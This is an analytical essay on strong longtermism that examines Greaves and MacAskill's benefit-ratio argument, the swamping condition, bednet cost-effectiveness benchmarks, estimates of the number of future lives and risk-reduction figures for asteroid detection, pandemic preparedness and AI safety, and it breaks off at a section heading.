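# Does comparing long-term with short-term expected value justify strong longtermism?

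## Strong longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our most important decisions today. The far future here begins about 100 years after the decision.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave the view its standard form in *The case for strong longtermism*. They estimate the most good a sum of money could do after the next century and divide it by the most good it could do within the century. They find that this benefit ratio is very large. Charities that distribute malaria bednets save a life for roughly $4,000, and it is hard to do more good in the near term with the same money. But on their estimates, work that lowers the risk of human extinction protects so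 many possible future lives that even a minute reduction in the risk is worth far more. They think accepting this would change much of what society now prioritizes. Critics have attacked the estimates, the method of combining them and the moral assumptions behind both.

### Expected value

This comparison is between expected values. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3. Over a very large number of draws, such tickets would pay about £3 each on average, although any single ticket pays either £300 or nothing. A buyer who cares only about the average would therefore buy the ticket at £2 but not at £4.

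The same calculation works with lives in place of pounds. A project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives, so by this measure it is better than saving four people for certain. Harms are subtracted, so if the project also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people, its expected value would drop to three lives and the certain rescue would be better. Greaves and MacAskill adopt this measure as a working assumption, though their definition of strong longtermism allows other ways of valuing risky options.

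Someone who pays £2 for the ticket and wins nothing made a good bet that turned out badly. An option's *ex ante* value is its value given the information available at the time, and its *ex post* value is the value of what it actually brings about. Strong longtermism is a claim about *ex ante* value, which makes it harder to defend than it may look. Even a trip to the shops probably changes which people come to exist centuries later, so its actual effects may be enormous. But nobody can foresee whether those effects will be good or bad, so they give the shopper no reason to go or to stay at home. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the view's wider forms, grants that the *ex post* claim is generally thought more plausible and aims his objections at the *ex ante* one.

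An action can also have high expected value and turn out to make no difference. A telescope survey that finds no asteroid on course for Earth saves nobody, but it may still have been well worth paying for when no one knew what it would find. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the argument does not require our efforts to actually make the difference between catastrophe and survival.

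### How the claim took its present form

The argument for strong longtermism predates the term. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013, Nick Beckstead concluded from somewhat broader assumptions that the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in expectation.

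In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, set out to free this conclusion from its dependence on extinction, space settlement and total utilitarianism. They began with a sum. Compare two actions. Let ΔS be the average difference between them in expected value, per unit of time, over the short run, which lasts until time *t*. Let ΔL be the same average over the long run, from *t* until some distant end point *T*. The total difference between the actions is then

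*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL.

If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years at constant population, the long run is about ten million years in expectation, or 100,000 times as long as a short run of one century. The long-run term is therefore larger than the short-run term once ΔL exceeds one hundred-thousandth of ΔS. Greaves and MacAskill called this a plausibility argument because it leaves open whether any real action meets this condition, and they spent much of the paper on that question.

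They concluded from it that, "in a wide class of decision situations", the option that is best *ex ante* belongs to a fairly small group of options with the best *ex ante* effects on the very long run. They allowed the long run to start either 100 or 1,000 years ahead, and described short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". Their central example was Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to spend it to improve the world as much as possible.

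The 2021 version is narrower in scope and more exact. It concerns only "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and it has two clauses:

(i) Any option that is near-best overall is also "near-best for the far future."

(ii) Any such option "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future."

A benefit is an increase in value over a status quo, which Greaves and MacAskill take to be a situation in which the money or time goes to waste. They doubt that choosing a different baseline would change much. An option is near-best if it provides most of the largest available benefit, and Thorstad suggests 90% as a possible threshold. "Much larger" means larger by some multiple.

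Suppose the best available option yields 100 units of benefit over all time. With a threshold of 90%, an option that yields 92 is near-best overall. Clause (i) requires that option to also achieve at least 90% of the highest available far-future benefit, and clause (ii) requires the great majority of its 92 units to come after the first 100 years.

If clause (i) is true, a donor can find the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects alone, and if clause (ii) is also true, those options are good mainly because of these effects. Both clauses are comparative. Greaves and MacAskill think the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the benefits of bednets, but they don't think the benefits of bednets are small in absolute terms.

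Greaves and MacAskill count three kinds of decision as the most important because so much present and future well-being depends on them: how a society spends money that can go to any cause, how an individual donor such as Shivani spends such money, and which career a person chooses. Their example of a career choice is Adam, a graduate who could train as either a development economist or a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. On their definition, strong longtermism is true if the clauses hold for these decisions, even if they hold for no others.

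This thesis is narrower in scope than the 2019 version, and clause (ii) adds a requirement about size by excluding cases where far-future benefits are no larger than near-future ones. The 2019 thesis could be true in such cases, as long as the best option also happened to be among the best for the far future.

How much the restriction matters comes out in Greaves and Tarsney's later paper, where they ask how far the standard argument reaches. They distinguish two versions:

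- *Minimal longtermism* is the claim that it is extremely important, for far-future reasons, that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to the existential risks that advanced technology creates. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of value about as bad.) Less than 2% of world GDP might be enough to satisfy it.
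- *Expansive longtermism* is the claim that there are many and varied ways to improve the far future greatly, that effects on the far future settle nearly every decision nearly everyone makes, and that all this would probably stay true for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to far-future ends.

Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard argument establishes only the minimal version, if it succeeds at all. They think the expansive version may be true, but that the case for it is much more speculative. So the standard argument on its own doesn't apply to everyday personal choices, or to how a health minister with a fixed remit should divide her budget.

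The current version of the paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (Oxford University Press, 2025), which has contributions from supporters and critics in philosophy, economics, law and other fields. Greaves and Tarsney, who cited the chapter before it was published, quote its main thesis in the same words as the 2021 version, "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today". The two clauses above, including the terms "near-best" and "much larger", come from the 2021 version.

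### Neighbouring claims

Both clauses are *axiological*, meaning that they are about how good the options are. Deontic strong longtermism is a claim about what one ought to do, and an option can be the best one without being obligatory. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the example of a child who asks you to wade into a shallow pond to fetch her football. Her joy may outweigh the damage to your clothes, so that wading in would have the best consequences, but it seems permissible to decline. Similarly, a person might agree that reducing extinction risk is the best use of her savings but deny that she has any duty to spend them that way. Greaves and MacAskill defend both theses, but they need an additional argument to get from the axiological thesis to the deontic one.

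Some weaker views are often given the same name, and one can accept all of them and still reject strong longtermism. The weakest is that future people matter. Greaves and colleagues support it with a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture a hundred years from now, where nothing else depends on the choice. It seems clear that one should save the two. The argument for strong longtermism uses this view as a premise, but the premise is far from enough to establish the conclusion, because someone who accepts it may still believe that nothing we can do will make a foreseeable difference to anyone a thousand years from now.

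Longtermism without the "strong" goes further than that. For Greaves and colleagues, it is roughly the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". There can be several key priorities, so a government that spent a tenth of its aid budget on the welfare of later centuries, and the rest on poverty and disease now, could fairly claim to hold this view. It would not have to agree that far-future effects dominate the comparison between the two kinds of spending.

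The belief that human extinction would be terrible is also distinct from strong longtermism, which ranks actions rather than outcomes. A person may regard extinction as the worst possible event and still think that another $100 does almost nothing to prevent it. She may also want to prevent it purely for the sake of the eight billion people alive today, which is a near-future reason. Strong longtermism could also be true even if extinction would not be terrible. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some very long futures would be much worse than others, such as those in which an AI system with bad aims holds power permanently, and that we can make such futures less likely.

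Still, Greaves and Tarsney concede that if reducing existential risks from technology were the only workable way to improve the far future, it would be more informative to say that those risks matter most. They worry that many hopeless projects get undeserved credit when the wider label groups them with one very valuable project.

### Swamping

The best option overall can also be near-best for the far future in two different ways. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy A brings 10 units of near-future benefit and 8 of far-future benefit, while policy B brings 4 and 3. Policy A is best for both periods, so a minister who considered only the near future would choose it too. Now add policy C, which brings 1 unit in the near future and 1,000 in the far future. Policy C is best overall only because of what happens after the first 100 years, and choosing it over A means giving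 up nine units of near-future benefit.

Thorstad calls an option like C a *swamping option*: its expected long-term benefits exceed in magnitude the expected short-term effects of any option available. In symbols, with E for expected value, ΔL and ΔS for an option's long-term and short-term effects relative to a baseline, and *o′* ranging over all the options, option *o* is swamping when

E[ΔL(*o*)] > max |E[ΔS(*o′*)]|.

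Policy A fails this test because 8 is less than 10. Thorstad uses the term "convergence thesis" for the idea that the best options for the near future are often close to the best for the far future too. Economic growth is a common candidate for such an option. If convergence always held, strong longtermism would require little that people do not already have reason to do. Greaves and MacAskill do not rely on convergence, so their case needs options like C. They allow that bednets might also be best for the far future, but they think this unlikely and cite Gregory Lewis's description of such a result as a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

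Thorstad accepts that there may have been at least one such case. In the 1990s the United States Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for about $70 million. He supposes that such an asteroid strikes about once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected strike would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, and that between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁵ future lives are at stake. Using the lowest population figure, he estimates a cost of about $7 per future life saved.

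Thorstad's own inputs do not give $7 a life. Multiplying 10¹³ lives by 1/6,000 and by 1/1,000,000 yields about 1,700 lives, or roughly $42,000 each, even if a warning always averts extinction. The $7 figure leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of a strike. At the bottom of the range, the survey therefore costs more per life saved than bednets, which cost $4,000. The two are about equal at around 10¹⁴ future lives, and above that Thorstad's verdict holds. He grants, for the sake of argument, that funding the survey was a swamping option for Congress, but he denies that many other decisions are like it.

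## The ratio of far-future to near-future benefits

Checking the two clauses of strong longtermism directly would mean working out the near-future and far-future effects of every option open to a donor. Greaves and MacAskill take a shorter route. They prove that the clauses follow if the benefit ratio is large enough, counting only far-future benefits that are available without net harm to the near future. For a society with money to spend on any cause, the argument runs:

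1. No available option has an expected near-future benefit of more than about 0.025 lives saved per $100, the figure for antimalarial bednets.
2. At least one available option does no net harm in the near future and has an expected far-future benefit far above 0.025 lives per $100.
3. So the highest far-future benefit attainable without net near-future harm is at least *n* times the highest near-future benefit, where *n* is much greater than 1.
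4. Wherever *n* is much greater than 1, every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. If we set aside options that do net near-future harm, every such option is also near-best for the far future.
5. This decision, together with the similar ones that individual donors and people choosing careers face, is among the most important today. So strong longtermism is true.

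Premise 1 caps the near-future benefits of every available option, so a single option above the cap would refute it. Premise 2 sets a minimum for far-future benefits that only one option has to meet. Greaves and MacAskill's examples are asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and how far the benefits of each exceed the cap depends heavily on how many future lives one expects. The example doesn't have to be the best option for the far future. As Greaves and Tarsney note, any better option would also owe most of its value to the far future, because its near-future benefits are capped.

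### Assumptions

To quantify these premises, Greaves and MacAskill assume expected value and total utilitarianism. They also assume that value adds up across periods, so an option's overall benefit is its near-future benefit plus its far-future benefit. They think the argument still holds under several relaxations of these assumptions, but that it may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

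The proof of premise 4 uses only one of the three assumptions, that value is additive. The other two help determine how large *n* is. Some moral views reject additivity. For example, someone might think a history in which life keeps improving is better than one with the same total well-being in which life keeps getting worse. On that view, how much value a good decade adds depends on what comes after it, so there is no separate near-future benefit to put in the ratio's denominator. Total utilitarianism avoids this problem because the value a life adds doesn't depend on what else happens.

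### The proof

For any option x, let N(x) be its near-future benefit, F(x) its far-future benefit and V(x) = N(x) + F(x) its overall benefit. Let N∗, F∗ and V∗ be the highest available value of each, which may come from three different options. Let F′ be the highest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm. Premise 3 then becomes

F′ ≥ nN∗.

An option counts as near-best overall if V(x) ≥ (1 − ε)V∗, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1. Suppose N∗ is 10 units and F′ is 100 units, so *n* = F′/N∗ = 10.

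The option that achieves F′ does no net near-future harm, so its overall benefit is at least F′. The best option overall does at least as well, which means V∗ is at least 100. A near-best option must therefore deliver at least (1 − ε)F′, or 90 units. At most N∗ of this, or 10 units, can come in the near future. The rest must come in the far future:

F(x) ≥ (1 − ε)F′ − N∗.

That leaves at least 80 units. The two results in the appendix to Greaves and MacAskill's paper restate this inequality. Since N∗ is at most F′/n,

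F(x) ≥ (1 − ε − 1/n)F′.

And since F′ is at least nN∗, and N∗ is at least N(x),

F(x) ≥ ((1 − ε)n − 1)N(x).

With *n* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the far-future benefit of a near-best option is at least 80% of F′ and at least eight times the option's near-future benefit.

Now let *n* = 2, with N∗ still at 10 units and F′ at 20. A near-best option needs at least 18 units, and up to 10 of them may come in the near future, so the proof guarantees only 8 for the far future. That is 40% of F′ and 0.8 times the near-future benefit. An option with 10 near-future and 8 far-future units could count as near-best, even though most of its value comes in the near future and it achieves less than half of the possible far-future benefit. A ratio of two to one is therefore too small to guarantee either clause.

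The guarantees for other values of *n*, with ε = 0.1, are:

| *n* | Far-future benefit as a share of F′, at least | Far-future benefit as a multiple of the option's own near-future benefit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 100 | 89% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 899 |

The multiple keeps growing with *n*, but the share never reaches 90%. If "near-best" means at least 90% of the maximum both overall and for the far future, the share established by the proof is always 1/*n* below what clause (i) requires. Greaves and MacAskill therefore allow a slightly lower threshold for the far future than for the overall value, though the difference is tiny once *n* is in the hundreds.

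### Options that harm the near future

The first result compares an option with F′, whereas clause (i) is about F∗, the highest far-future benefit of any option. The two can differ if some options do net near-future harm. In the example with *n* = 10, suppose we add an option that does 300 units of harm in the near future and brings 350 units of benefit in the far future. Its overall benefit is 50, so the harmless option worth 100 is still better. But the harmless option now achieves only 29% of the highest far-future benefit, so clause (i) fails. Clause (ii) still holds because the second result doesn't involve F∗. This is why Greaves and MacAskill prove clause (i) only after removing any options that do net expected harm in the near future.

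The shortened list may omit the best option. If the harmful option did only 30 units of harm in the near future, its overall benefit would be 320, more than three times that of the harmless option. The proof would still be valid if we deleted the harmful option, but it wouldn't show whether that option was best. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether, on total utilitarian assumptions, the best option is to sacrifice people now for the sake of people later.

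Greaves and MacAskill call the restriction innocuous in the context of their argument. Their discussion of atrocities gives a reason that would support this. They think that when an option promotes the long-term good by violating a serious moral constraint, there is almost always another option that does about as much long-term good without the violation. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. If they are right, F′ is usually close to F∗ and clause (i) roughly survives on the full list. But their judgement about which options exist needs its own evidence.

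"Net harm" also has a narrow meaning here, because it is measured against a baseline in which the money is wasted. By this measure, a donor who moves $1 million from bednets to asteroid detection does no net near-future harm, even though, at $4,000 a life, about 250 people die whom the bednets would have saved. Excluding harmful options does not prevent such losses.

### Bednets as the benchmark

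The figure of $4,000 a life comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and at that rate $100 saves 0.025 lives. Saving a life costs much more than the price of a net because most nets don't prevent a death. In GiveWell's (2021) example of a grant for nets in Guinea, $4,500 paid for about 1,001 nets, of which people used about 795, protecting 1,431 people. About 12 of those people would have died each year from any cause without nets, compared with about 11.4 with them. Over the 2.1 years that the nets gave protection, they averted about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell reduces this figure to 1.0 because other funders respond to such a grant by moving some of their own money elsewhere.

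Nets now cost somewhat more per life. GiveWell (2021), last updated in November 2025, puts the average for its 2022–2024 net grants at $5,500, or 0.018 lives per $100. Nets are the most expensive of the four programmes in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, and the cheapest, vitamin A supplements, costs $3,500 a life, or 0.029 lives per $100. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell expects its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to avert 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 each. So 0.025 lives per $100 is still a reasonable round number, and replacing it with any of these figures would change the benefit ratio by less than a factor of 1.5.

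Greaves and MacAskill also assume that nets could absorb very large sums without becoming less cost-effective, but GiveWell expects costs to rise as funders use up the best opportunities. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption therefore raises the cap and makes strong longtermism harder to establish.

A bigger risk to the argument is that some other option does far more near-future good than bednets. If an option does *k* times as much near-future good per dollar, N∗ rises by a factor of *k* and *n* falls to n/k. If *n* is 1,000 against bednets, an option 100 times as good still leaves a ratio of 10, but if *n* is 30, an option only 15 times as good lowers the ratio to 2. A ratio of 30 is realistic for some long-term work. The forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* points out that in a toy model from the paper's 2019 version, shaping a future world government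 was only about 30 times as valuable as giving to bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill mention two kinds of option that might do better. One is work to reduce animal suffering in factory farms, which they leave aside to avoid comparing different species. Such work could raise the cap a great deal if a dollar helps many animals and their suffering counts for a lot. The effect on the ratio is harder to judge, because animals would then also have to count on the far-future side, where Greaves and MacAskill count only humans and descendants of at least comparable moral status.

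They also allow that a speculative project might do more near-term good than bednets. This matters because the cap is supposed to be the highest *expected* near-future benefit, whether or not rigorous evidence supports it. Estimates for work on pandemics or AI lack such evidence too. Suppose a $100 million research programme had a 10% chance of producing a vaccine that would save five million lives this century. Its expected cost would be $200 per life saved, making it 20 times as cost-effective as bednets.

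It is hard to know whether such programmes exist. Greaves and MacAskill report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried hard to find better ways to help people in the short term and struggled. More recent figures also suggest that much better options are hard to find. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants were on average 16 times as cost-effective as the yardstick it uses to compare programmes, and it gives the same multiple for the Congo nets. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects its 2026 support for GiveWell to bring the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own funding bar. A few grants may be far better than the average, and there may be better options that nobody has assessed. Still, a near-term option hundreds of times better than bednets looks unlikely, at least if we count only benefits to humans.

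Reducing extinction risk could itself do more near-term good than bednets, since it also protects the eight billion people alive today. This would not weaken the argument much, because the same reduction in risk protects both present and future people. If it turns out to be easier to achieve than we thought, near-future and far-future benefits rise together.

The cap covers only near-future benefits, so it leaves out whatever bednets do after the first hundred years. Children who survive malaria may have descendants, and their countries may become richer. These later effects count as far-future benefits, just as the distant effects of asteroid detection do. Suppose $100 spent on bednets also did as much good after the next century as saving one life. The benefit ratio would then be at least 1/0.025 = 40, and bednets would be an example in favour of strong longtermism. A donor might be right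 to keep buying them, but mostly because of their effects on the far future.

### The value of the future and the value of an action

How much good an action does depends on the difference it makes, not on the total value of the future. So even if far more people will live in the future than are alive now, the benefit ratio is still needed to tell whether work on the future does more good.

Greaves and Tarsney suggest that a typical low estimate of the number of future lives is 10¹⁶, with about 10⁸ of them in the next hundred years. The next century would then account for 0.000001% of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy. (The 10⁸ looks like a mistake, since roughly that many people are born every year. With the 10¹⁰ lives per century that Greaves and MacAskill use for an Earthbound population, the share is 0.0001%.) Both percentages describe what is at stake in a catastrophe.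 To draw conclusions about the value of an action, Greaves and Tarsney rely on a separate premise, that society can significantly reduce the risks.

Suppose that a trillion people will live after the next century if humanity survives, over a hundred times as many as are alive today. If spending $100 lowers the chance of extinction by one in 4,000 trillion, its expected far-future benefit is 0.00025 lives, a hundredth of what the same money achieves when spent on bednets. To match bednets, the spending would have to lower the chance by one in 40 trillion. Knowing that a trillion lives are at stake doesn't tell us which of these reductions is closer to what $100 can achieve.

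Only some ways of improving the future become more valuable as the future gets longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that reducing existential risk is one of them. An existential catastrophe could happen in our own time and would rule out any recovery, so the expected value of preventing one is proportional to the value of everything that would have followed. But the value of bringing progress forward does not scale with how long humanity lasts, Ord finds in a *Summary thread* on the chapters of *Essays on Longtermism*.

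An action that affects the whole future doesn't always become more valuable as that future gets longer. Suppose human life is worth 10 units a year now and will rise to a steady 100 units a year, until humanity ends on a fixed date. If we bring every later stage forward by one year, we lose a year worth 10 units and add a year worth 100 at the end. The gain is 90 units whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a billion. By contrast, reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million gains about 1 unit if humanity lasts ten thousand years and about 100,000 units if it lasts a billion.

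The difference that the *next* $100 makes also matters, and it may be far from the average. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 lives at $5,000 each, and a further $2 million elsewhere, saving 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but someone who donates after the charity has raised the first million pays $8,000 per life.

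Returns can fall much more steeply for long-term work. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Spaceguard Survey of near-Earth asteroids reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. On their figures, finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 km wide would reduce it by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, roughly 1,700 times less. They limit their claim to current levels of spending, and are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world GDP already went to the most valuable long-term work.

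A commenter on *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* asks why we shouldn't just rank interventions by their expected benefit per extra dollar and fund the best, whichever period they help. The post's author replies that this is the right ideal, but every real model leaves most of the world out. A model that stops after a few decades, as he thinks GiveWell's do, cannot show that an option is good for the far future, so it helps to ask explicitly whether the omitted effects are large. Another comment objects to accepting longtermism first and then using it to judge interventions, arguing that estimates for particular interventions should decide whether to accept it. The benefit ratio fits this objection, because nobody can say how large *n* is without first estimating what a particular project would achieve.

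## How the ratio depends on the number of future lives

When an intervention works by lowering the risk of human extinction, the benefit ratio takes a simple form. Let N now stand for the number of people we should expect to live in the far future if humanity survives, and let *r* be the amount by which $100 lowers the probability of extinction. The $100 then saves N × *r* far-future lives in expectation. Dividing by the 0.025 lives it would save through bednets gives

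ratio = (N × *r*) / 0.025 = 40 × N × *r*.

The ratio is proportional to both N and *r*, so overestimating either by a factor of ten inflates the ratio by a factor of ten. Suppose N is 10¹⁴ and a programme lowers extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is a million lives. Saving a million lives with bednets would cost $4 billion, so the programme is as cost-effective as bednets at that price and ten times as cost-effective at $400 million.

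The formula credits the programme with all of N, which is too generous if some later catastrophe would probably have ended humanity anyway.

### Where the population figures come from

Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios for N from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute. For each scenario, Newberry multiplies the number of centuries civilisation lasts by its carrying capacity, the number of people that the available resources could support. He treats the carrying capacity as the number of lives per century.

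He starts from natural extinction risk to estimate how long humanity would last if it stayed on Earth. Our species is old enough that this risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. He settles on one million years, or 10⁴ centuries. He holds the population constant at about 11 billion, the United Nations projection for 2100, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ lives.

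If humanity spreads through the Solar System, the Sun's energy limits its population. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by two billion and gets a capacity of 2 × 10¹⁹. Civilisation could end after a million years or last until the Sun leaves its present phase in about five billion, and he takes a rough midpoint of 2.5 billion. For the Milky Way, he multiplies the capacity by the number of stars. His upper limit on duration is the end of star formation, ten trillion years from now. He takes the midpoint and halves it, in case the vacuum of space is unstable and collapses.

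The digital scenarios replace people with conscious computer programs. Newberry assumes that 1% of the available sunlight could power such minds about as efficiently as food powers a human brain. On Earth this gives about 140 trillion of them. (That total comes from a footnote that uses 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and 12 watts per mind. The main text has 1,730 terawatts and 20 watts, which would give fewer than one trillion.)

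Greaves and MacAskill use six of his eleven rows:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The rows they leave out include one with only 10¹³ lives, based on the age of our own species, and two for a civilisation that spreads to other galaxies, with up to 10⁵⁴ lives.

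Some of these entries do not follow from Newberry's inputs. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people by 10¹¹ stars gives 2 × 10³⁰ lives per century for the Milky Way, but the table lists 10²⁵. The corrected rate and his estimate of 2.5 trillion years give about 5 × 10⁴⁰ lives for the scenario. The published figure is therefore too low, and correcting it would help Greaves and MacAskill's case.

Correcting another error weakens Greaves and MacAskill's case. Newberry calculates N for an "extremely conservative reader" who gives the Solar System scenario a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out anything larger, and thinks that only a trillionth of future resources will support digital minds. He reports 10²⁸ lives. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10²⁷ lives gives an expected 10²³, and the digital minds add only a thousandth to that. The corrected estimate is below 10²⁴, which Greaves and MacAskill hold is the minimum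 for any reasonable estimate of N.

Newberry objects to earlier figures from Nick Bostrom because they estimate how many people *could* exist, while calculating an expected value requires the number who *will*. Much the same objection applies to Newberry's own totals, because they assume that civilisation fills its carrying capacity and stays there. Each total is at best an expected number on that assumption.

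### Why the largest scenario dominates

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody lives after the next century, a 49.99% chance that humanity lasts a million years on Earth and a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way. Weighted by their probabilities, these scenarios contribute 0, 5 × 10¹³ and 10³² lives to the expected number of future lives. The total is about 10³², although this person is 99.99% confident that the actual number will be 10¹⁴ or less.

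Pessimism about survival has little effect on N, the expected number of future lives. A 50% credence in there being no future halves N, and a 90% credence divides it by ten. There is no comparable limit on how much optimism can raise N. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone who expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, then assigns a 1% chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years. Adding that 1% chance multiplies N by about 100.

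They argue that it would be overconfident to give the large scenarios almost no credence, since there is no known scientific obstacle to space settlement or to conscious digital minds. This is a good reason not to assign these scenarios a probability of zero, but it is much less help in choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and N differs by a factor of a million between the two.

Greaves and MacAskill are sympathetic to the worry that tiny credences in speculative scenarios would then drive the whole argument. So they run their calculations with three values of N:

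- The main estimate is 10²⁴. A 0.1% chance of a settled Solar System would be enough to produce it, as would a one-in-a-trillion chance of a settled Milky Way.
- The low estimate is 10¹⁸, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of a settled Solar System, with no digital minds and no settlement further out.
- The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, the Earth scenario alone.

The restricted estimate can also come from a small chance of a long future. Greaves and colleagues reach 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for the next billion years, and counting no future lives in the other 99.9% of cases. So someone who expects humanity to last a million years can agree on N with someone who thinks it will almost certainly end soon.

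The largest scenario dominates only if credence falls more slowly than the number of lives grows. Under the Doomsday Argument, which Newberry discusses as a possible objection, credence falls just as fast as the number of lives grows. According to this argument, we should regard our place in the order of all human births as random. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so if the total is 10¹⁴, we are among the first thousandth, and the chance of being that early is 1 in 1,000. In general, the chance that the total exceeds *x* is 10¹¹/*x*. A future ten times as large is then ten times less likely, so every tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected number of lives.

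Newberry gives three replies to the argument. First, philosophers dispute it, partly because one's own existence may be evidence for a large total number of people, which would cancel the argument's effect. Second, given infinite time, the argument still yields an infinite expected number of people. Third, it gives at most a starting probability, which we should revise using other evidence about our prospects.

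The reply about infinity works only if nothing limits the total. With an upper limit K, the expected total is

10¹¹ × (1 + ln(K/10¹¹)).

Even if K is 10⁴⁵, the figure for a digital Milky Way, this comes to about 8 × 10¹² lives, less than a tenth of the restricted estimate. Newberry's case against the Doomsday Argument therefore depends on the other two replies. They seem reasonable to me by the standards of this area, but anthropic reasoning is unsettled, as he says.

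### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

The other quantity in the formula is *r*, the reduction in extinction risk per $100. Greaves and MacAskill estimate *r* for three kinds of work.

For asteroid detection, they use inputs from Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021). The chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. An impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and advance warning would reduce that danger by 5%. Finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion. The whole programme would therefore reduce the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹² (1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05), or 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100.

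The impact rate is based on the record of past impacts and on surveys of the sky. The other probabilities are much less well supported. Newberry calls the 5% a "place-holder", since nobody has deflected an asteroid on course for Earth, and says there is no consensus that even a very large impact could cause extinction.

His report also gives a far more favourable figure for the same work, just under $1,800 per life at N = 10¹⁴, which would beat bednets. That calculation leaves out the 1% and the 5%, although he includes them when he evaluates past surveys. Including both raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life, which agrees with Greaves and MacAskill.

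For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic within a century. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the highest estimate, whose method they consider flawed, and take the geometric mean of the other two, about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1% of its value. This makes *r* about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

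For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the total risk by 0.001 percentage points, so *r* is 10⁻¹².

The table shows lives saved per $100, with the benefit ratio in brackets. The last column gives the break-even N, 0.025/*r*, at which the work does as much good as bednets.

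| Work | N = 10²⁴ | N = 10¹⁸ | N = 10¹⁴ | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 (12 million) | 0.3 (12) | 0.00003 (0.0012) | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million (8 billion) | 200 (8,000) | 0.02 (0.8) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety | 1 trillion (40 trillion) | 1 million (40 million) | 100 (4,000) | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

All three beat bednets by enormous margins on the main estimate. On the low estimate, asteroid detection has a ratio of only 12, which would drop to about 1 if warning reduced the danger by 0.4% instead of 5%. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety passes. Greaves and MacAskill say the benefit ratio is large even on this estimate, but among their examples that a donor can still fund, only AI safety supports that claim.

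### Which input carries each case

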